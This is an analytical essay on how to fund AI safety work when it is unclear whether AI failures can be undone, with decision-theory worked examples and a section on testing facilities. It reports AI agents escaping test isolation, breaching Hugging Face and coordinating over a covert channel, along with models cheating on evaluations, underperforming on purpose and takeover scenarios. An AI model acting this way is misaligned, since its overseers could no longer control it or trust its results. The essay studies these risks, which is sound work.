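# AI safety investments that keep their value whether or not failures are recoverable

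## Two views on whether an AI failure can be undone

People in AI safety have disagreed for years about what would follow a serious alignment failure, in which an advanced AI system does not pursue the goals its developers intend. Some expect that people would notice the failure, survive it and correct it, much as engineers fix faults after an air crash. Others expect that, beyond some level of capability, the first serious failure would permanently end human control, so nobody would be able to correct it.

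Governments, companies and charities have to spend money before anyone settles whether AI failures can be undone, so they have reason to look for investments that would be worthwhile either way. There are five main candidates. Testing facilities give evaluators the equipment, staff and access they need to find out what a model can do and tends to do, ideally before its release. Interpretability tools help auditors work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, so that they need not take its written answers on trust. Compute governance tracks, verifies or limits the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Shutdown and rollback capacity lets an operator switch a system off or replace it with an earlier version, but somebody has to build it before the emergency. Trained staff in governments and independent bodies can interpret the evidence from all of this and decide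 how to respond.

### What makes a failure recoverable

A failure is recoverable if all three of these conditions are met. Somebody must notice it. The means of correcting it (the off switch, the backups, the people with authority to order a halt) must survive it. And there must be time to use those means before the damage becomes permanent or the system gets out of reach.

An incident in July 2026 met all three, though OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was slow to notice it. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced, running them as agents that carried out long tasks on their own. The models got past the controls that should have isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that OpenAI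 detected suspicious activity about six days after the intrusion, told Hugging Face the next day and then announced tighter isolation and monitoring. The detection came soon enough this time, but it might not have with a more capable system that was trying to entrench itself. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026) that incidents of this sort had done "very small-scale harms", but that the harms from very powerful systems might be irreversible.

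A failure is recoverable if people can still stop its cause and prevent a repeat, even if some have died. This doesn't require that society be able to give up AI altogether. Nobody could now withdraw the internet, yet engineers replace faulty parts of it every day. A recoverable failure can also go uncorrected. A developer may notice a fault and be able to fix it, but settle for a patch that hides the symptom because the product is selling. Some alignment researchers who expect plenty of warning think disaster is most likely to happen this way, with humanity missing every one of many chances to prevent it.

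Whether an AI failure can be undone depends as much on the setting in which the model runs as on the model itself. Operators who log a model's actions and have rehearsed shutting it down may recover from misbehaviour that might have caused a lasting loss had they done neither.

### The one-try view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known proponent of the one-try view, which holds that at some level of AI capability the first serious failure cannot be corrected, so the first attempt at that level has to succeed. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) explains the view at length, largely to correct what he regards as wilful misreadings of it. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than humanity.

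Much of the essay describes historical cases in which competent people prepared carefully and then had no second chance. NASA's Mars Observer probe cost $813 million and left Earth in 1992. Its builders had experience from earlier probes, could run tests on the ground, and knew the relevant physics exactly. NASA lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. In the 1930s, France built the Maginot Line of forts along much of its border but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its generals thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to move up. The Germans were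 quicker, and whatever the French army learned came too late to help it in that war.

These cases match the conditions for recoverability fairly closely. Nobody noticed the leak on the Mars Observer. On the Viking 1 lander, another of Yudkowsky's examples, a faulty software update cut the link engineers needed to send a correction. France saw what was happening and still had an army, but had run out of time.

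Yudkowsky argues that developers can experiment safely only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone. If such a system reasons correctly, it will see that it could not win against humanity and so has little reason to try, whatever its goals, while a superintelligence may see that it could win. Good behaviour in safe experiments is therefore weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky compares this to judging whether someone can handle a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. He adds that the step from today's AI to superintelligence is far bigger than NASA's step from testing in a vacuum chamber to operating in space, and that AI developers understand what goes on inside their models much less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

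He accepts that earlier systems teach researchers something, that a takeover need not be instantaneous, and that people could survive some mistakes with a superintelligence. But he argues that small recoverable failures can happen within a large attempt that is not recoverable. A new shoe company, for example, can redesign its shoe many times, but it usually gets one chance to become a business before the money runs out. He applies the same reasoning to safety nets. If the plan is for several superintelligences to police one another, he counts the whole arrangement as the single attempt.

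The historical cases show that careful testing can miss the problem that destroys a mission, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky himself says that NASA's methods succeed more often than not, and Germany's attack through the Ardennes worked even though it was also a single try. A task that allows only one attempt may still be quite likely to go well. The argument depends mostly on a further claim, that nobody understands AI models well enough to reason from weak ones to very strong ones. For that claim, the essay relies mostly on arguments Yudkowsky has made elsewhere.

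### When a try becomes critical

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that the phrase "first critical try", read loosely, covers almost anything. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water isn't poisoned, since a drinker who is wrong won't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. People also get some very complex things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. The frightening claim about AI is that no such settings exist, and a person can reject that claim while accepting that there will be a critical try.

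Carlsmith defines the critical try as the transition from a situation where humanity is safe because no AI could carry out a takeover to one where safety depends on what some AI chooses to do. The transition happens when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it chose to try. People may not know when they are making this transition, and later, more powerful systems may bring further ones. Carlsmith distinguishes four versions of the advantage.

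| Type of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other agents | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to any single system |
| Coordination | A set of agents able to act together | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to hold others in check |
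| Short-term correlation | Many agents that each seek power within a short period, with no joint plan | Harder still, because cutting the links between agents does not prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents that each seek power over a long period, with no joint plan | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to notice and correct each instance |

Carlsmith suggests two ways that failures could be correlated, with many agents misbehaving at about the same time without a shared plan. A war or a natural disaster could make a grab for power more promising for many agents at once, or one agent's open attempt could prompt others to join in before people restored order. Whether people can recover depends on how close together the failures come. If two agents escape from their developers six months apart, people can deal with the first escape and regain full control before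 the second, but perhaps not if the escapes are a few days apart.

He thinks that some of these critical tries can be avoided without forgoing superhuman AI. Spreading power widely and continually improving defensive technology could keep any single agent from being able to take over. To prevent a coordinated takeover, developers could rely less on AI agents for defence, use AI tools that do not pursue goals of their own, and prevent agents from communicating privately with one another. He is not very hopeful that this last measure would work on highly superintelligent agents, and he expects that some set of agents will eventually have a coordination advantage if development continues unabated.

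The Hugging Face incident gives a little evidence on private channels. According to Avcioglu, the agents turned an internal system for distributing software packages into an unauthorised message board, which they used to share technical information and coordinate without human direction. Because they were taking part in the same company's tests, their cooperation is little evidence of whether rival systems set to guard one another would collude. But the incident does suggest that withholding a channel is not enough to stop agents from communicating.

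### Two forms of the many-try view

Proponents of the many-try view think most failures will be partial and correctable, so people can learn from them and make AI safer. They fall into two groups, which disagree with Yudkowsky on different points.

Christiano and the alignment researcher Sam Marks accept that there will be critical tries, but they think people can be better prepared for them than Yudkowsky suggests. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano (2022) agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try but argued that researchers can learn from earlier experiments and failures. He expected developers to train systems continuously as their intelligence gradually rose, without a drastic leap that safety methods would have to survive. He thought researchers could study how an AI might fake good behaviour before any AI could do it dangerously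 well. He also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. Marks similarly suggested at the time that systems may start deceiving people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch them and improve their methods.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on many bleak points. Both think a takeover might well look like an abrupt coup. They also think companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. Christiano concluded that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" without having as large an effect on the scientific one. The distinction is useful because an investment may help with one problem and do nothing for the other.

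Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, doubt that there will be a single critical try. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, and in 2025 they predicted that its effects would spread over decades, at the pace organisations can change. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably on less important decisions before anyone trusted it with an important one. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem in which defenders have real advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internals. They favour resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes, over restricting who may build powerful AI.

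Evidence since then has been mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the risk lay mainly in deployment, where customers and regulators can slow adoption. The Hugging Face intrusion, however, came out of a developer's internal tests, and OpenAI attributes most of it to an unreleased research model that customers had not yet had reason to distrust. The companies involved did contain the damage, as an advocate of resilience would predict. Capabilities have also improved quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's figures from a benchmark of freelance jobs of about ten hours each, on which AI systems went from completing fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably to around 40% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that their prediction concerned adoption, while benchmarks measure what a method can do. Even so, giving AI systems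 larger responsibilities gradually protects people only if they have time to react to what goes wrong at each step.

The two groups can be wrong independently. If AI agents become able to overpower humanity, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about the kind of problem AI poses, but Christiano and Marks will not yet have been wrong, since they expected this to happen and hoped to be prepared for it.

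### How much learning carries over

In 2022, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky conflated the claim that alignment must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that nothing learned beforehand can help. Oliver Habryka, defending Yudkowsky's 2026 essay in the discussion below it, made a similar complaint about the critics, writing that they kept swapping "enough" for "anything". If an artist asks whether she will sell enough paintings this month to cover the rent, telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question.

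Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that the disagreement must then be about how much of what people learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones, and that the essay has no argument that could determine the amount. Marks agreed. Greenblatt and Marks have the stronger argument here. Yudkowsky's cases show that lessons can fall short, which neither of them denies. How far they fall short with AI is an empirical question, and analogies with space probes can give only rough guidance on it.

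Marks restated his own position in the same exchange, and it lends itself to a little arithmetic. At each level of AI capability, he holds, there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. Call these probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, each one assuming that humanity has come through the levels before. The chance of coming through *n* levels is then

(1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ).

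If there were ten levels with a 5% risk at each, to use illustrative numbers, humanity would have about a 60% chance of getting through all ten. If preparation with weaker systems halved the risk at every level, the chance would rise to about 78%. Marks believes that preparation can reduce these risks substantially. By preparation he means alignment research on weaker systems, hardening the world against attack, and getting as much useful work as possible out of AI before it becomes dangerous. He says its effect depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. In these terms, Yudkowsky's position is that at least one of the risks is close to 100% and that work on weaker systems will barely reduce it.

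The number of levels also matters, because if the same risk recurred forever, the chance of survival would shrink towards zero however small the risk was. Marks expects a limited number of levels, ending either in catastrophe or in a handover to AI systems that will manage the rest properly. One participant in the discussion objected that these systems would keep building more capable successors long after people had stopped contributing, so most of the dangerous transitions would come after the handover.

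A person can give weight to both views without being certain of either, as Christiano's recent statements show. In September 2026, according to Infobae, he put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, and that if developers took the fastest and easiest path it would be "something like a coin flip". He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. By a takeover he means a situation in which anyone trying to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military, which is an irrecoverable failure by any definition. He still describes the available fixes as promising, if partial, and proposes slowing down to improve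 on them.

Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% could think the one-try view is much more likely than that to be correct, because they could be sure that a critical try is coming and still be fairly confident that it will go well. The probability that the one-try view is correct also matters to funders. A funder who puts it at 30% has reason to ask what a testing laboratory would contribute at a critical try, and to give more than twice as much weight to what it would do about the ordinary faults that people can find and fix.

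## How to tell whether an investment pays off under both views

A funder who gives the one-try view a 30% chance of being right has to compare three kinds of project: those that would help mainly at a critical try, those that would help mainly with ordinary faults, and those that would help with both. Advocates of the third kind sometimes argue only that the money could do no harm. For example, Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, discusses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that assesses AI models, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He sees "essentially no downside" to properly funding it at about $84 million a year. That may well be true, but the money might still do more good elsewhere.

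### Three tests

The no-regret test is the weakest. An investment passes if its benefit exceeds its cost whether the one-try view or the many-try view is correct. The test compares the investment only with leaving the money unspent.

The expected-value test compares an investment with the other things the money could buy. If *p* is the probability that the one-try view is correct, an investment worth *x* under that view and *y* under the many-try view has an expected value of *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. It passes if, for some value of *p*, nothing else at the same price has a higher expected value. A funder then has to check whether their own *p* is one of those values.

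An investment passes the dominance test if it is at least as good as every alternative under each view. Someone certain of the one-try view and someone certain of the many-try view would both choose it, so nobody would need to estimate *p*.

A shared investment needs to pass both the expected-value test and the no-regret test. An investment that dominates passes the expected-value test whatever *p* is. But an investment can pass the expected-value test and fail the no-regret test, because a project that is useless under the many-try view may still be the best investment for someone sure of the one-try view.

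The no-regret and dominance tests differ in what they count as a cost. Many testing laboratories will pass the no-regret test if the only cost counted is the money spent. But a laboratory has to dominate every alternative if the cost includes its opportunity cost, which is the value of what the money would have achieved in its best other use under each view.

### What happened to "no-regret" in climate policy

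Climate policy has long used the no-regret test. Watkiss, Hunt and Savage (2014) explain in *Early VfM Adaptation Toolkit*, a guide for the UK's aid ministry, that the idea first applied to cutting emissions. Energy efficiency, for instance, can save more than it costs while lowering emissions. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change then defined no-regret adaptation as measures that bring net benefits whether or not humans are changing the climate. Examples include more efficient irrigation and reducing crop losses after harvest. Watkiss and colleagues remark that many such measures are just economic development.

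"Low-regret" has no agreed meaning. Watkiss and colleagues found that some writers use it for measures that would be no-regret except for their opportunity or transaction costs. Others use it for measures that are probably worthwhile in today's climate and would also help later, or for low-cost measures that would bring large benefits if the climate changed a lot. Still others mean measures that work tolerably across many possible climates or that planners can alter as they learn. A measure can easily have one of these properties without the others, and studies disagree about whether some measures are low-regret or high-regret.

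The idea was popular despite its loose definition. In *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, Preston, Mustelin and Maloney searched the adaptation literature from 2003 to 2012 and found 108 documents that used the language of no regrets, low regrets or win-win options. Of these, 71 endorsed the approach and three criticised it. Few writers say whose regret they mean. Preston and his co-authors doubt that many options are truly no-regret, because the label is accurate only if the opportunity costs are acceptable or offset by side benefits, and everyone affected agrees that the measure is good. They also warn that cautious measures soon reach their limits, and that taking one step can weaken demand for the next. AI funders face a similar risk if an easy shared project crowds out specialised work.

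If no-regret measures are so good, someone should already have carried them out. Watkiss and colleagues suggest that one reason they haven't is that the opportunity costs are often high. Farming methods that cope better with a changing climate may take land out of production or need extra labour at the start. Farmers may also lack finance or information. Watney blames the US government's failure to fund its AI centre properly on inertia, competing priorities and low political salience. If inertia is the reason, officials overlooked a good project, but they may have been right to pass it over if its opportunity cost was high.

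Some measures labeled no-regret fail even the basic requirement. A survey by Lisa Dilling and colleagues, reported in Nature Climate Change (2015), covered more than 150 texts on adaptation policies that people considered worthwhile regardless of climate change. Many of the policies reduced vulnerability, but some unexpectedly increased it. Calling an investment no-regret means predicting how it will perform in each future, and that prediction can be wrong.

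The enormous stakes of AI support a large total budget for preparing to regulate it, but they don't help rank the projects within that budget, so such accounting is still necessary. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. They reason that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of its helping with the most important invention in history would repay the cost many times over. By the same reasoning, a rival project with a 10% chance of helping to the same extent would also be worth funding, and its expected benefit would be twice as large.

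### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A funder has 1 unit of money, and every project costs 1 unit. Each pair of figures gives a project's value if the one-try view is correct, then if the many-try view is correct.

- A one-try specialist project is worth (10, 0).
- A many-try specialist project is worth (0, 6).
- A shared tool is worth (4, 3).

The shared tool passes the no-regret test because it returns four times its cost under one view and three times under the other. Neither specialist passes, since each is worthless if the other view is correct. A funder who required every project to be no-regret would therefore buy the shared tool.

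Suppose instead that the funder puts 40% of the money into the one-try specialist and 60% into the many-try specialist, and that each returns value in proportion to what it receives. The result is worth (4, 3.6), which equals the shared tool under the one-try view and beats it under the many-try view. A 45/55 split is worth (4.5, 3.3), which beats the shared tool under both. The split as a whole is no-regret even though neither of its parts is, so a funder who applied the test to each project separately would rule out the better use of the money.

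The shared tool also fails the expected-value test. Its expected value is 3 + *p*, while the one-try specialist's is 10*p* and the many-try specialist's is 6(1 − *p*). The one-try specialist is better than the tool when *p* is above 1/3, and the many-try specialist is better when *p* is below 3/7. These ranges overlap, so at least one specialist is better than the tool whatever the funder believes. For example, at *p* = 0.3, the tool's expected value is 3.3 and the many-try specialist's is 4.2.

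### When a shared tool is the better buy

A general condition follows from the same reasoning. Let the one-try specialist be worth (*a*, 0) and the many-try specialist (0, *b*), and let the funder give a share *s* of the money to the first and the rest to the second. With linear returns, where half the money buys half the benefit, the split is worth (*sa*, (1 − *s*)*b*). To match a shared tool worth (*x*, *y*) if the one-try view is correct, *s* must be at least *x*/*a*. To match it if the many-try view is correct, 1 − *s* must be at least *y*/*b*. One budget can cover both shares only if they add up to no more than 1. So no split can match the shared tool under both views when

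*x*/*a* + *y*/*b* > 1.

In the example, the sum is 4/10 + 3/6 = 0.9, which is below the required 1. A better tool, worth (6, 4), would score 6/10 + 4/6, or about 1.27. It would have the highest expected value for any *p* between 0.25 and 0.5, and its expected value for the funder, whose *p* is 0.3, would be 4.6. It still wouldn't dominate, because someone sure of the one-try view would do better with the one-try specialist. To dominate both specialists, it would have to be worth at least (10, 6), and a tool that does two jobs can rarely match the best specialist at each.

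The condition is easier to use than it looks, because each fraction compares benefits under a single view. A funder only has to estimate what share of the best specialist's benefit the shared tool would deliver under each view, without weighing an averted extinction against an averted fraud. The answer depends on which specialists the funder considers. Someone who thinks a campaign for an international halt to AI development is the best one-try project, and a very good one, will set *a* much higher than someone who considers only technical research, and will find fewer shared tools worth buying.

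The condition helps to show when it is worthwhile for people who disagree about AI risk to fund the same work. Suppose one funder has a *p* of 0.1, another has a *p* of 0.8, and each has 1 unit to spend. If each buys their favoured specialist, together they get (10, 6). If both buy the (6, 4) tool, they get (12, 8), which is better whichever of them is right. But they would need an agreement, because each would still prefer to spend their own unit on a specialist. If the only shared tool were the (4, 3) one, both buying it would get them (8, 6), and they would do better to buy their specialists.

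Real projects rarely have linear returns. When returns diminish, the first money spent on each specialist does the most good, which favours splitting the money between them. Suppose the benefit of each specialist grows with the square root of its share. A 40/60 split is then worth about (6.3, 4.6), which beats even the (6, 4) tool. But diminishing returns favour the shared tool if the specialised fields already have plenty of money, because the comparison depends on what the next unit of spending would achieve. If that unit would bring only 5 from the one-try specialist and 4 from the many-try specialist, the original (4, 3) tool scores 4/5 + 3/4 = 1.55 and becomes a good buy.

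Fixed costs are a reason not to split a budget. Forty per cent of the price of a secure computing facility may buy no facility, in which case the funder cannot achieve the calculated (4, 3.6).

### Choosing by regret

Many people would rather not put a number on *p*. Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't require one. For each view, the funder works out the most the money could achieve if that view were correct. A choice's regret under that view is how far it falls short of that amount. The funder then picks the choice whose largest regret across the views is smallest.

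| How the funder spends 1 unit | Regret if the one-try view is correct | Regret if the many-try view is correct | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-try specialist (10, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Many-try specialist (0, 6) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared tool (4, 3) | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Better shared tool (6, 4) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 62.5/37.5 split between the one-try and many-try specialists (6.25, 2.25) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
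| 75% on the better tool and 25% on the one-try specialist (7, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A funder who can fund only one project would take the better shared tool. A funder who can divide the money would put three quarters into that tool and a quarter into the one-try specialist. The (4, 3) tool is no-regret in the ordinary sense, but it does no better than the one-try specialist. The name "no-regret" is misleading by Savage's definition, because a funder who buys the (4, 3) tool gives up 6 if the one-try view is correct.

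Minimax regret has a serious weakness for this problem, because it favours whichever view has more at stake, however unlikely that view is. If a funder decided that everything achieved under the one-try view was worth a hundred times more because it protected all future generations, the rule would put nearly all the money into the one-try specialist, even if *p* were one in a million.

Adding an option that the funder doesn't choose can also change the rule's recommendation. Suppose the funder must choose one of four projects: the two specialists, the (4, 3) tool and a tool worth (6, 1). The rule picks the (6, 1) tool, whose largest regret is 5. Adding a many-try project worth (0, 9) raises the regret of every project that does little under the many-try view, and the rule switches to the (4, 3) tool, even though the funder doesn't buy the new project. A funder could still use minimax regret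 to see how badly each choice might turn out, but should hesitate to base the decision on it.

### Option value

So far the funder has had to decide everything at the start, but some investments are valuable because they let people decide later. The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced this idea, called option value, in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964). *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) recounts one of his examples, a privately owned park of giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most that person would pay and still loses money, so closing the park looks efficient. But some people who aren't visiting now would pay to keep the option of visiting later, and the owner has no way to charge them.

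Weisbrod thought that option value would be large only for things that people use rarely and unpredictably, cannot store, and can restart only at great expense. Hospitals have these features, and so do teams that can investigate an AI emergency. In *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, Richard Zeckhauser objected that if a park's owner charged each visitor the most they would pay, visiting would leave them no better off, so they would pay nothing to keep the option of visiting. Likewise, emergency powers are worth having only if the benefits of using them would outweigh the drawbacks.

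In 1974, two papers described a different source of option value, which economists often call quasi-option value. Claude Henry wrote one, and Arrow and Fisher (1974) wrote the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) restated the model simply in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it wild for the time being. Development is permanent. By the second period, the planner will know which use is worth more. Someone who has kept the land wild can then choose the better use, while someone who must settle the matter today can choose only the use that is better on average. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two:

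E[max(*D*, *W*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*W*]),

where *D* and *W* are the second-period values of developed and wild land, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The difference is never negative, and it exists even for a planner who does not mind risk. The kind of option value that grew out of Weisbrod's work depends on people's attitude to risk and can be negative.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now, or wait to see whether prices rise, holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as a cost of building. Fisher argues that this value is the same quantity as in the land model. Being able to wait is valuable only because the firm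 will learn about prices, which is useful only because it can still act on what it learns. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a later proof that the two quantities are distinct but related.

Option value can count for or against early spending. In the land and factory examples, keeping an option open means holding back, but in AI safety it often means spending early, because a capacity must be built before anyone can use it. The OECD describes a similar tension in climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could not get back, but may allow warming it could not reverse.

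A two-period example, again with illustrative numbers, shows what it takes for early spending to pay. A capacity to halt an AI system costs 1 to build today. In the next period there is a 50% chance that the system proves dangerous. Using the capacity would cost 4 in lost business and would avert a loss of 10 if the danger was real. An operator who builds it, waits for the evidence and uses it only against a real danger can expect to gain

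0.5 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 2.

An operator who builds it and halts the system immediately can expect 0.5 × 10 − 4 − 1 = 0, the same as from doing nothing. The chance to wait and see is worth 2.

That result relies on three conditions. The first is that the loss must be irreversible, or at least cost more to repair than to prevent. If the operator could repair the damage afterwards for 3, paying 4 for the capacity to avoid it would be a waste of money.

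The operator must also expect to learn about the danger in time. If evidence appeared in only half of the dangerous cases, the expected gain would fall from 2 to 0.5. If it appeared in a third of them, the capacity would only break even.

Finally, building the capacity must take longer than the warning allows. An operator sure of having time to build after the warning would spend the 1 only when necessary, and could expect 0.5 × (10 − 4 − 1) = 2.5. With these numbers, building early is better if the chance of having enough time later is below 80%. Winter and Bullock think governments will not have enough time, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

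Different conditions are in doubt under each view of AI risk. Under the one-try view, the loss at a critical try is irreversible by definition, but it may come without warning, and even with a warning, a shutdown may fail at any of several steps. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the many-try view, people will have a lot of evidence, but they could repair much of the damage and would often have time to build what they need. The case for building options early is strongest for people who agree with Christiano and Marks that useful warnings will come before an irreversible failure.

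Option value is hard to measure. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than settling more ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. According to the chapter, there are too few studies to tell whether this is generally true. If it also holds for AI, funders will gain more from better estimates of what a testing facility or a shutdown system would achieve than from refining the theory of option value.

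### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, developed a different approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It addresses what they call deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. People who argue about whether AI failures are recoverable disagree on at least the first two.

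Robust decision making starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and run the model again. They want a plan that does well enough across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. The agency had drawn up a long-range plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures and found that in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. This mostly happened when rainfall fell by at least 10%, noticeably less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported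 water more than expected. When the agency kept the same early investments but added a check every five years and a commitment to respond if supply fell behind demand, the number of these failures dropped to about 30. It chose a version that also expanded water recycling and storage, which left 25. Local ratepayers who doubted climate change could also support the plan.

The method's most useful question for AI funders is what they would have to believe to prefer one option to another. In the worked example, a specialist is a better choice than the (6, 4) tool only if *p* is below 0.25 or above 0.5. Two funders who put *p* at 0.3 and 0.45 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should buy the (6, 4) tool. The question can also expose an undefended assumption. When the US Congress was considering whether to renew federal terrorism insurance in 2007, two government agencies calculated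 that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that they had assumed a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. Under almost any other assumption, renewal would save taxpayers money.

Robust decision making would be harder to apply to AI as a whole. The water agency had a workable model of how rain becomes tap water, but no one has a comparable model of how an AI system might escape human control. Lempert, Popper and Bankes acknowledged in 2003 that no accepted standards existed for judging the software that generates the possible futures. Counting bad cases also treats a 25% rise in water bills the same as a tripling, so it would be a poor way to compare a costly AI accident with human extinction.

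Most of the improvement in the water plan came from checking every five years and correcting what had gone wrong. An AI safety plan built the same way would do well in futures where a missed problem can wait until the next review. According to the one-try view, a problem missed at a critical try cannot wait, so a funder would have to test the plan separately against that case.

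## Facilities for testing AI systems

People have reason to test AI systems whether or not they expect failures to be recoverable. Those who expect unrecoverable failures want to learn that a system is dangerous before anyone relies on it, while those who expect recoverable ones want to find faults, fix them and check that the fixes work. The same computers, staff and contracts can serve both purposes, so a funder who set up two specialised laboratories would pay for most of these twice.

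The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems in about two years. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A testing facility contributes to all three, but each of its parts contributes something different.

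| Part of the facility | What it delivers before release | What it delivers after release |
|---|---|---|
| Task suites (sets of problems with a way to score the answers) | Evidence of a dangerous ability, and so a reason to withhold the system or add safeguards | Scores from earlier systems, which let testers spot a change |
| Isolated test environments (computers cut off from the outside world) | Somewhere to try dangerous tasks without harming anyone | Somewhere to re-enact an incident |
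| Skill at drawing out a model's full ability | Some assurance that a low score reflects a low ability | A way to find out whether users could get more from a model than its first testers did |
| Access agreements | Tests of unreleased models, including versions without safeguards | Logs, training records and staff to interview |
| Rights to publish | A warning that the developer cannot suppress | A public account of what went wrong |

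### What testers have found

Test results affected how OpenAI prepared to release its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out this level of ability, so it did more to test its safeguards and security controls before the launch. OpenAI alone decided how cautious to be in response to the results.

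After a system is released, much of a testing facility's value comes from finding ordinary faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. CAISI staff found two new security flaws, which they first thought attackers could not use. They then combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

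Repeating a test on successive models also gives testers a baseline for judging new ones. According to the UK government, AISI's staff took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models, but several hours, about forty times as long, for a later generation. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than previous OpenAI models had.

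A low score may understate a model's ability, for example because the testers gave it poor tools or stopped it too soon. Models also cheat, which makes their scores hard to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

A model might also do badly on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, reports that some models could do this when told to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing it unprompted. AISI has also run an exercise comparing ten ways to detect deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had an AI review the model's reasoning, which suggested that the model was probably not holding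 back, and had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. Both checks relied on access that the public doesn't have.

### How fast the tests wear out

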